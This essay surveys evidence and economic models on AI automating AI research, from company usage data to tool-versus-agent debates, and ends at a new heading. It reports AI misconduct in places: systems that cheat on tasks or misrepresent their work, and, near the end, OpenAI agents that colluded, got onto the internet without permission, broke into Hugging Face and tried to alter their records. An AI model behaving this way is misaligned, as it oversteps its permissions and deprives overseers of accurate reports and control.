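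Two months earlier, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had made a similar claim, rating the company's GPT-5.6 above most human interns (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research*). Yet in its safety report on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI judged that none of them reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The two statements are compatible because the threshold requires much more help than an intern provides. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model reaches it when it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

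OpenAI's staff use coding agents heavily. At the start of 2026 the typical researcher made only modest use of them. By mid-August the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that most of the growth came after late July, and guessed that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Agents in the research organisation now run for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work.

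These figures measure the inputs to research, and OpenAI knows less about the results. The number of experiments per researcher is at its highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also has far more computing power than it had then. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time, and computing power may become more of a constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

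The agents seem to remove some delays. Several teams held regular hours when colleagues could bring them broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions and spent the time improving its systems. Posts in one of the main technical help channels also declined. This saving is easy to overlook because it frees both the researcher who was stuck and the expert who would have helped.

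The agents still need help with longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort tasks by how long they would take a person and to judge which succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Many of them might have failed without that help.

Agents could provide a large uplift even if they need human intervention. If every six-hour task needed ten minutes of a researcher's attention, one person could look after 36 agents. Finding 36 tasks worth doing may be harder. OpenAI classified its researchers' use of agents using Epoch AI's list of tasks and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. A plan is much shorter than the program that carries it out, so planning would take up little of the text even if agents did all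 of it. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Google has published less than Anthropic and OpenAI. In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Without knowing those degrees, nobody can compare its use of AI with that of the other two companies.

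### Research without a scoring rule

The results differ when the task is a whole research project that no program can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the two resulting studies and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

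Two studies are little evidence, and people may be hard to please when they judge someone else's answer to their own question. At least one automated system has generated ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a major conference. Still, Kirgis and colleagues found the same division as the companies did. The agents could build and run what a study needed, but they were much less reliable at producing something an expert would accept as a finding. Chan and colleagues add that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. Detecting a misleading paper may take an expert days, which is much harder than timing a program.

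### Has progress itself sped up?

If AI has made research much faster, the models should be improving faster too. When Anthropic brought out Mythos Preview in April 2026, it looked for such a change in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues use. The answer depended heavily on where it placed the start of the new trend:

| Start of the new trend | Growth before (points a year) | Growth after (points a year) | Ratio |
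|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The second ratio is based on a single jump between two models released two months apart, so it is weak evidence of a lasting trend. A larger training run or a person's good idea, rather than AI's help, may also have caused the jump. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

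Later scores support that caution. In Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no lasting change as large as Anthropic's table might suggest. Todd reached a similar view in May in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, after looking at benchmarks, revenue and the price of computing. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

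Ramez Naam, who had described Intel as a self-improving superintelligence, is more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's report shows success rates rising, but it counts only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents and whose outcome the classifier could establish. If researchers learn which tasks agents handle well, the success rate will rise even if the agents do not improve. The rate can also fall while agents improve, if growing trust leads researchers to give them harder tasks.

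AI may be contributing to progress even though the trend is steady. Chip makers kept up a steady pace for forty years by employing 18 times as many researchers, and AI's help may likewise be offsetting the growing difficulty of each improvement. If so, progress would slow without it. But the laboratories were also adding chips and staff throughout this period. The pace stayed roughly constant while all these inputs grew, so there is no sign yet of a loop that accelerates by itself.

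### Companies that measure themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to measure, measured it and decided what to publish. Fortune noted that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, published its account while preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for an industry-wide pause. Large numbers could help with both aims. Even so, the company published several results that weaken its case, including the 20 per cent figure on researchers' good decisions.

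Using AI as the judge creates a more specific problem. Claude judged the research decisions and rated the work in Anthropic's index. It also judged whether coding sessions had succeeded, and by its assessment the success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. A judge may favour solutions similar to those it would have produced. If the company replaces the judge with a newer model, part of any change in the results may come from the new judge.

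METR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This let METR test the company's reasoning, but only using material the company supplied. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders should write the survey questions and ask the laboratories to put them to their staff.

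Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that would be harder to misread. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than people. If AI were replacing researchers, this share should rise. Companies already keep the necessary accounts, and no one has to judge the quality of the work. The share would also rise if chips became more expensive, so it would need to be read alongside other figures. Chan and colleagues, who include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, want governments to consider making standard reports compulsory.

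### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of these figures existed. Seventeen of the researchers described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research while people still set the overall direction, and finally runs complete cycles of research by itself. Anthropic now rates its work on a scale that follows a similar order, and by that scale it is at the second stage.

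The researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough for the remaining steps, while academics more often expected to need a breakthrough. People in the companies said that they had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong, and some academics replied that companies answerable to investors have a reason to exaggerate. CSET describes a similar split among observers of the field. Some take the use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

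Eleven of those interviewed named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of ideas. The rejected studies and the results on researchers' good decisions suggest that this was a real weakness, at least in the models of mid-2026.

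The interviews are less useful for deciding whether runaway self-improvement could begin while people are still involved. Field and colleagues told participants that an intelligence explosion meant exponential growth that, past a certain point, sustains itself without human intervention. That definition excludes a runaway that continues to depend on people. The sample was also not random. The researchers approached 182 people, many of whom had worked on the subject, and 25 agreed to take part.

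Participants also expected outsiders to see less as the systems improved. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. Anthropic took a step in this direction in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on how well it would help outsiders develop advanced language models. Willison reports that the company withdrew the policy after researchers protested.

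Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for a future in which AI does most of the development but people still set directions and judge results. It argues that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each person can direct far more work than before. Compounding does not follow from this, because the gain is limited if people must still choose the directions. Suppose that choosing directions used to take 5 per cent of a researcher's time, and that AI now does the rest instantly. The researcher becomes 20 times as productive, but the next model cannot raise that figure unless it also helps choose directions.

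One professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that once the human becomes the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

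## Models of a research loop that still needs people

Suppose that only people can do a fifth of the work of improving AI, and that nothing makes them faster at it. If AI does the other four-fifths s times as fast as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ s).

If people still have to do a fifth of the work, an AI that does the rest four times as fast makes the whole job 2.5 times as fast. One that works 16 times as fast makes the job four times as fast, and even an infinitely fast one can't make it more than five times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Running many projects side by side doesn't raise the limit, because each project still needs a fifth of the staff time it used to, so the same staff can finish at most five times as many.

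A loop with this limit can still accelerate for a while. Suppose that the speed of AI's part rises in proportion to the level of the software, and that the rest of the loop has a strength of 0.8, as in the chip industry. AI then adds strength equal to its share of the time the job now takes. At first that share is 80 per cent, so AI adds 0.8 and the total is 1.6. Once AI is 16 times as fast, its part takes only a fifth of the remaining time, so it adds 0.2 and the total falls to one. Growth peaks at that point, at 2.3 times its original rate, and is back to the original rate when AI is about 3,000 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues find the same pattern in a training process with two necessary steps when AI improves only one of them.

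### Necessary people and limiting people

The limit of five holds because no amount of machine work can fully replace the missing human work. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI to a 2017 paper in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. The results of such models depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another.

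The table shows how much research speeds up when AI work increases and human work stays the same. The two count equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the AI work | 1,000 times the AI work | Unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x | no limit |

The first row repeats the fixed-share limit, with people doing half of the work. Whenever the elasticity is below one, extra AI work eventually adds almost nothing, so scarce human time stops the acceleration unless the rest of the loop is strong enough to sustain it without AI's help.

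With an elasticity of exactly one, research output is the square root of human work times AI work. People are necessary, because output is zero without them. But each extra 1 per cent of AI work adds about 0.5 per cent to output, however much AI work there already is. If AI work grows in proportion to the level of the software, and the rest of the loop again has a strength of 0.8, the total strength stays at 1.3. Scarce human time weakens this loop but never stops it, so self-improvement runs away even though the research still needs people. With an elasticity above one, AI could do the research without people.

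An input can therefore be necessary without setting a limit, but this is doubtful for human work in AI research. In the GitHub study, the elasticity between code and human work was only 0.25, lower than in any row of the table.

A loop with a low elasticity can still run away if the human part keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. In the model, better technology lets the same chips do more AI research. It also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, by a fixed percentage for each 1 per cent improvement in the technology.

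The second effect raises the limit itself. If the human part of the job falls from 20 per cent to 10, AI can speed up the whole job by at most ten times instead of five. With the chip industry's strength of 0.8, the human part would have to shrink by more than 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent of progress, or about 13 per cent for each doubling. If it did, and AI also kept getting faster at its own part, growth would keep accelerating even though people stayed in the loop, working as much as ever but doing a shrinking share of a growing amount of research.

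### Three factors

Cunningham and colleagues don't need to know exactly how people and AI combine. They ask how much total research effort rises when models get better, whoever supplies it. For self-sustaining acceleration, three factors must multiply to more than one:

1. The return to research is the percentage by which the efficiency of AI software eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. By one estimate, efficiency has been tripling every year. Staff numbers and the supply of chips have roughly tripled every year too, so this factor is about 1.
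2. The second factor is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. There is almost no direct evidence for it.
3. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient. Doubling the computing used for training adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the paper assumes that doubling efficiency does the same. In the units of the calculation, this factor is 6.5.

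The first factor is 1 and the third is 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 only if the second is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This gives the condition of 15 per cent more research effort per point. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over 16 points, is about 9 per cent (0.087) a point, which makes the product 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

This number is the fraction of the gap between the loop's strength without AI's help and a strength of one that the help fills. It is not itself a loop strength, although both have a threshold of one. If the loop had a strength of 0.8 without that help, the gap would be 0.2, and filling 56 per cent of it would raise the strength to 0.91. Starting from 0.5, filling the same fraction would raise it to 0.78.

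The product changes a good deal when the inputs do:

| Change to the calculation | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Uplift is 2x instead of 4x | 0.28 |
| Staff account for 41% of research spending | 0.23 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |

The third row accounts for research also needing chips. If a company divides its budget sensibly, 1 per cent more work from its staff raises research effort by only 1 per cent multiplied by the staff's share of the budget. In an online discussion, Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, cited a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, which makes the staff's share 41 per cent. The last row uses a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and assumes that research effort still only triples. Only this change takes the product past the threshold, and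 combining it with the 41 per cent staff share would bring the product down to about 0.5.

An average over 16 points may also understate the latest step. If uplift had risen from 1x to only 1.4x over the first ten points, then to 4x over the last six, the product for those six points alone would be about 1.1. This pattern is invented, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

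They also suggest estimating the second factor from company accounts. According to research from 2023, one more point on the index is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running them gives the effect on total research effort. At 30 per cent, that share would have to be about half before the product of the factors reached one. At 15 per cent, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. If this is right, a runaway could begin while people are still doing research, but only after much of the budget was being spent on machines.

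Outsiders don't know how large that share is. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This means the share was at most 1 per cent at the start, but it could be almost any size now.

Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a note published by METR, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The figure of 0.56 shows, at most, that the average gain of the past two years was probably too small for runaway self-improvement.

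### A reproduction number for AI

An epidemic spreads if each case leads on average to more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to improvements in AI. The system he models is the whole process of making AI, and it can include people. The reproduction number is

(possible gain in research productivity × fraction of the gain that gets through) ÷ increase in difficulty,

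with the gain and the increase in difficulty both measured for the same small improvement in AI. Improvements build on one another if the result is above one. On a logarithmic scale of efficiency, it is equivalent to Cunningham and colleagues' product.

People matter most in determining what fraction of a gain gets through. A better model may produce good research that is lost because nobody has time to check it, there are no chips to test it on, or it never becomes part of the next model. Suppose an improvement could make research 6 per cent more productive but also makes the next improvement 4 per cent harder. The reproduction number is 0.75 if half of the gain gets through and 1.2 if 80 per cent does.

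Making human reviewers more effective could therefore start runaway self-improvement, while removing them could prevent it if more faulty work then spoiled the next model. Burtsev notes that a process with many people in it can pass on most of its gains, while a highly autonomous one may pass on few. But the fraction passed on may also fall as output grows. If reviewers can handle 100 results a week, they can get through 80 per cent of the work when agents produce 125 results, but only 10 per cent when agents produce 1,000.

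More staff or chips can speed up research without changing the reproduction number, and a number above one may have no visible effect for a long time. When research is fast, the delay before each improvement becomes a better research tool limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. With a reproduction number of 1.2, a small lead takes at least 1.9 years to double if the delay is six months, and at least 3.8 years if it is a year.

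Burtsev also shows that a group of laboratories can sustain a runaway that none of them could sustain alone. Suppose that any improvement at one of two laboratories leads to a further 0.7 of that improvement there and 0.4 at the other. An improvement of 1 at the first laboratory then leads to a total of 1.1 in the next round and 1.21 in the one after, and the total keeps growing by 10 per cent a round. Improvements can spread through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs, so moves like those from Engelbart's laboratory to Xerox could help a whole industry to cross the threshold.

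In Burtsev's simulations, an open group of laboratories, none above the threshold at the start, takes 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to a much more capable kind. Closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though their baseline research effort is 25 per cent greater. In another simulation, the reproduction number never reaches one, but the more capable kind still arrives 22 years earlier with AI's help. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the possibilities, and there is no direct evidence for most of them.

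### The time a round takes

Ord has a stronger result about this delay, the loop's generation time. Each round of improvement adds a finite amount, so AI could become infinitely capable by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds took place before then. The rounds would have to keep getting shorter, with no lower limit, and shrink fast enough for their total to be finite. Rounds of a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on would all fit into two years. But if they took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and AI would never become infinitely capable, however much it improved in each round.

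Human review makes this kind of explosion impossible. If someone has to read the results and approve the next round, each round lasts at least as long as the review. Suppose each round makes AI 10 per cent better, and the work takes 26 weeks in the first round and half as long in each one after that. Without review, infinitely many rounds would fit into a year. With a week of review in each round, growth would start at about 20 per cent a year, speed up, and level off at about 140-fold a year. With 13 weeks of review, it would start at 14 per cent and level off at 46 per cent.

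But acceleration can sustain itself without reaching infinity. If the gain per round also kept rising, from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, the yearly growth rate would keep rising even with 13 weeks of review in every round. Bigger changes would probably take longer to check, though, unless reviewers began to approve work they didn't understand.

People are not the only reason a round takes time. Ord describes loops of very different lengths. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving the main training run takes months, and changing the software around a model can take seconds. He doubts the fastest loops could go on for long by themselves, because they improve only a small part of the whole.

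Ord thinks it plausible that human research will drive exponential growth at first, and that growth will then accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter. In this sequence, the acceleration fades as AI finishes taking over from people. Once rounds cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster, and it eventually levels off. A runaway would therefore begin with people still in the loop, although their shrinking role would drive it.

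Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether growth will explode. A loop strength above one is some evidence that it will, but the strength may change later. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring ten years of progress every year.

### Chips instead of people

Even a laboratory without people would need chips to run its experiments. If thinking cannot replace experiments, a shortage of chips can stop the loop, just as a shortage of human time can.

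In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and research computing can replace each other. They looked at how the mix of the two changed with their relative cost. If companies readily switch to whichever has become cheaper, one can probably replace the other. In their main model the two were strong substitutes, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

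Their second model gave nearly the opposite result. Here they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If those runs use 100 times as much computing, each useful experiment does too, so a laboratory with 100 times as many chips can run no more experiments than before. On that assumption, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, and extra researchers, human or artificial, would add very little. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

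More efficient software would not solve the problem in the second model. Experiments would need less compute, but the effective size of the largest runs would grow by the same proportion. The assumption itself is less certain. A small experiment may show little about what works at full scale, but researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions.

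The research organisation Forethought looked at a case in between. The formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* implies that, with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. This is close to the 32-fold limit in the second row of the earlier table, except that here the limiting input is chips instead of people. Forethought quotes Epoch AI's view that if the two inputs are complements, an acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". That limit might not be much comfort, since at 30 times today's pace a year's progress would take 12 days. Whitfill has also suggested that the elasticity may fall over time, in which case a loop could take off and then fizzle out when the elasticity dropped below one.

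### Loops through chips and money

All this takes the number of chips as given, but better AI could help people design more efficient chips and earn the money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects. Research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so, as with Burtsev's laboratories, no single industry has to cross the threshold alone.

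In their simulation, AI does all software research but automates only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. People no longer do software research, but they still do most of the work in the larger loop that supplies it with chips and money. Among the economic models, this is the clearest case of an explosion that includes people. They find that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

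The six years should not be read as a forecast, because growth models of this kind use continuous equations, which leave out the time that each round takes. Ord's objection therefore applies to them, especially for hardware, where a new factory or manufacturing process takes years. In a review of the economic research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research may not transform growth by itself, and that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would do so more reliably.

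The money loop already exists in a weak form. When a company's models improve, it can usually earn or raise more money and buy more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on investors' expectations as well as on revenue from the models. People outside the industry can also interrupt the loop. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

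### After full automation and just before it

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Its main calculation begins when AI does all of the research. Chan and colleagues take the historical returns to research from work by Ho and Whitfill, and they assume that the number of effective AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality. The loop strength is then 1.39, and each doubling of quality makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

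Even a small human share of the work changes this result a lot. If the same figures apply, but people keep 5 per cent of the work and that part neither shrinks nor speeds up, growth peaks at only about 1.5 times its starting rate. It reaches that peak after the software has become seven times as good, and then declines. The peak is lower than in the example where people keep a fifth of the work, because improvements in AI software seem to get harder much faster than improvements in chips.

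The figures are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill studied three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for the return to research, where anything above one means acceleration after full automation. In two of the three areas, the range of likely values extends below one. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers. Their data also come from years when computing was growing fast, so some of the progress they credit to research may have come from added computing power. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the return.

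Accounting for chips could change the conclusion. According to a forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which describes this work, including the computing that experiments need cuts the return about threefold, to below one. Past data may also be a poor guide to a workforce that grows so quickly. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test, which compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. That test works best if new researchers can all make progress at the same time, but they have to solve some problems one after another.

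Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's help has not yet reached the threshold but is likely approaching it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent estimate. They also say that nobody has the data to show which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

They do give an idea of how much work people might have to supervise. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and in one test, AI systems used about 500,000 to do a day of research. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. If 2,000 people had to check everything these systems did, each would have 10,000 days' worth of research to check every day. They could look at only a tiny sample or a short summary, unless most of the AI researchers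 waited for them.

Based on the same estimates, once people had become the limiting part, the human work needed for a given amount of research would have to fall by roughly 40 per cent with each doubling of software quality to keep growth from slowing. If software quality doubled every 4.5 months, that work would have to halve about every six months. People could remain necessary throughout, but the loop would stop accelerating once their part shrank more slowly than that.

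## Proposals to keep AI a tool

In several of these models, self-improvement keeps accelerating only while the human share of the work keeps shrinking. Developers have some choice about that share, since they could build AI that advises researchers and leaves the decisions and actions to them. Several writers have proposed something like this, though mostly to make AI safer rather than to slow its improvement.

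### Google Maps as a model for AI

The best-known proposal to keep AI a tool comes from Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the institute where Yudkowsky worked. Its researchers assumed that a highly capable AI would act in the world to achieve some goal, so they were looking for a safe goal. Karnofsky replied that hardly any software works like that. Google Maps plans routes far better than a person, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

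Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to the second of two steps:

1. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, using the data they have.
2. The tool displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives. The agent carries the action out.

Wherever finding an answer can be separated from acting on it, programmers can have the program display the answer instead of acting on it. In AI research, such a tool might recommend a change to the training code and predict the effects, and a researcher would decide whether to make the change.

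A tool that advises people on how to improve it is already part of a feedback loop, since good advice leads to a better tool, which gives better advice. Karnofsky accepted that a tool could be part of a powerful self-improvement process. He suggested that the process could end after a set number of rounds, or at a chosen level of ability, and produce a new tool. This would stop the loop at chosen points but would not limit its speed between them, and someone would have to decide at each stop whether to start it again.

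He also expected people to check a tool's work less as they gained experience with it. The tool might at first only suggest what data to collect, and programmers could later drop human review of particular steps once those steps clearly worked as intended. Dropping any single review on those grounds is sensible, but people who keep doing so will gradually remove themselves from the process.

### Why tools might not stay tools

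Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that such an arrangement would be unstable. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech, because developers and users would make the change. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. As AI gets faster, a person who has to approve its actions becomes the slowest step, so removing that person brings a larger and larger gain.
2. Customers want results, not advice. A driver would rather arrive without driving than get good directions.
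3. People who mostly approve a machine's choices lose their skills, until they cause more errors than they correct.
4. AI that acts learns better than AI that only answers, because it can choose its data, try things and see what happens.
5. So people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools.

Coding assistants are a good test, because in 2023 most of them fitted Karnofsky's description. Autocomplete left the programmer to accept or ignore each suggestion. Truell (2026), who runs the company that makes the code editor Cursor, reports in *The third era of AI software development* that about 2.5 times as many people used Cursor's autocomplete as used its agents in March 2025. By February 2026, twice as many used the agents. By then, agents running by themselves on remote computers wrote 35 per cent of the changes that the company merged into its own software.

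Gwern uses Amdahl's law to argue that the slowest step limits the whole process, giving the example of a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay. Truell's account of programming supports this premise. An agent on the programmer's own machine needs frequent replies and competes for the machine's computing power, so one person can manage only a few. A remote agent works for hours without help and returns with logs, a video and a working preview. The overseer limited how many agents could work at once, and Cursor raised the limit by requiring less of the programmer's attention.

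Users also moved to agents quickly, as Gwern's second premise implies, though Cursor had an interest in encouraging them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise attributes the companies' work on agents to business sense and customer demand. But demand doesn't prove that agents deliver more of what customers value. In the GitHub study, saved changes to code rose by 180 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. Competition can still lead companies to remove people from a process before anyone knows how much removing them helps.

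The premise about lost skills has the least support so far. Gwern points out that human error now accounts for most airline accidents, and doubts that pilots still make flying safer. But accident figures include the crashes pilots cause and omit those they prevent, so they can't show whether pilots make flying safer. Chess is a better example, since players did end up making their engines play worse. In programming, the company that doubled its output did not have to undo a larger share of its changes when people reviewed fewer of them. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose the expertise to find and fix problems in it. That is plausible, but they do not claim to have measured it.

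The evidence that agents learn better is mixed. The language models inside coding assistants got much of their ability from predicting existing text, which involves no action. Gwern concedes that trial and error is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But after learning from text, models became much better programmers by learning from their own attempts, just as AlphaGo first imitated human games and then surpassed them by playing against itself. This kind of learning may soon matter more. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a model better than they are.

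Gwern argues that, given enough data, an agent can never be worse than a tool, because it can always choose to do nothing except communicate. By the same reasoning, a company could train an agent by letting it act in a closed test environment, then sell it only as an adviser. Limiting an AI to advice is harder in AI research, because choosing data and running experiments are a large part of the work and would be left to people.

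Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from acting, but this also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. A coding assistant that asks permission before each command becomes an agent when its user tells it to stop asking. The AI might even recommend this change. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan that stays within their resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. A manager who asked a coding assistant for the quickest way to fix a long list of bugs could likewise be told to let it work without asking permission, and that advice might well be correct.

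Gwern accepts that laws or the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and claims only that there will always be pressure to adopt them. Three years of coding assistants fit that claim well. Truell says the autocomplete era lasted nearly two years and thinks the next era, in which programmers direct agents step by step, may last less than a year.

### Many tools and no self-improving machine

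Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts most of the pressure towards automation but draws a different conclusion from it. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks of AI as a set of services, such as translation, design or the testing of software. Developing new services is itself a service. His argument for rapid progress is short:

1. Suppose that AI advances until it can speed up or take over any human task, one task after another.
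2. The parts of AI research that AI doesn't yet do are human tasks.
3. So AI will gradually speed up or take over all of AI research.

The work of improving AI is divided into loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Different programs can do these tasks, so none has to be good at everything. To build a translator, one program might search for a network design and another might train the network, which would then only translate. Each program does a limited job, and its developers can test it and release it as a fixed version. Together the programs improve AI technology without any one of them improving itself.

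Drexler therefore accepts that AI research could run away. He calls automating that research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, with a pace that has "no obvious limits", and says the mechanisms are already operating. But he rejects the idea that this requires an autonomous agent that rewrites itself. Such an agent would be harder to build than a collection of services, and he sees nothing useful that only the agent could do. Rapid AI progress might produce such an agent, but the agent would not be its cause.

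He also explains how people could stay in charge without slowing the research down. He distinguishes three roles:

- In participation, a person does some of the work inside the loop, and the loop may have to wait.
- In guidance, a person sets goals and judges results from outside the loop.
- In monitoring, a person watches for danger and can step in.

Human involvement delays AI research only when people participate in the work itself, and Drexler considers their participation optional in basic research. New products that affect the public would still need a great deal of human involvement, but he places their development outside the fast inner loop of research. His proposal thus keeps people in control of AI research while taking them out of that loop. Slow human work would no longer limit the pace of research, so the proposal relies on people to notice when they should slow it down.

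Outside guidance delays research if the research has to wait for it. Suppose a committee meets every four weeks to review progress. If research becomes ten times as fast, each meeting has to cover what used to be 40 weeks of work. To keep each review as small as before, the committee would have to meet about every three days. It could let the research continue while it deliberated, but several more rounds of research might then build on a mistake before the committee warned about it.

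Events since 2019 support much of Drexler's account. AlphaEvolve and Google's chip-layout program are bounded tools that improve parts of AI development, and companies still release models as fixed versions instead of letting them rewrite themselves. But at Anthropic, Claude writes code, reviews it and proposes experiments, so one general model does many jobs that Drexler thought separate programs would do.

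Giving AI systems limited tasks has also turned out to be a weak way to contain them. Drexler argues that developers can easily disrupt collusion between AI systems, though he also calls for more study of how to avoid agent-like behaviour in collections of services. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each with a limited task and supposedly isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

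### An intelligence explosion with people in it

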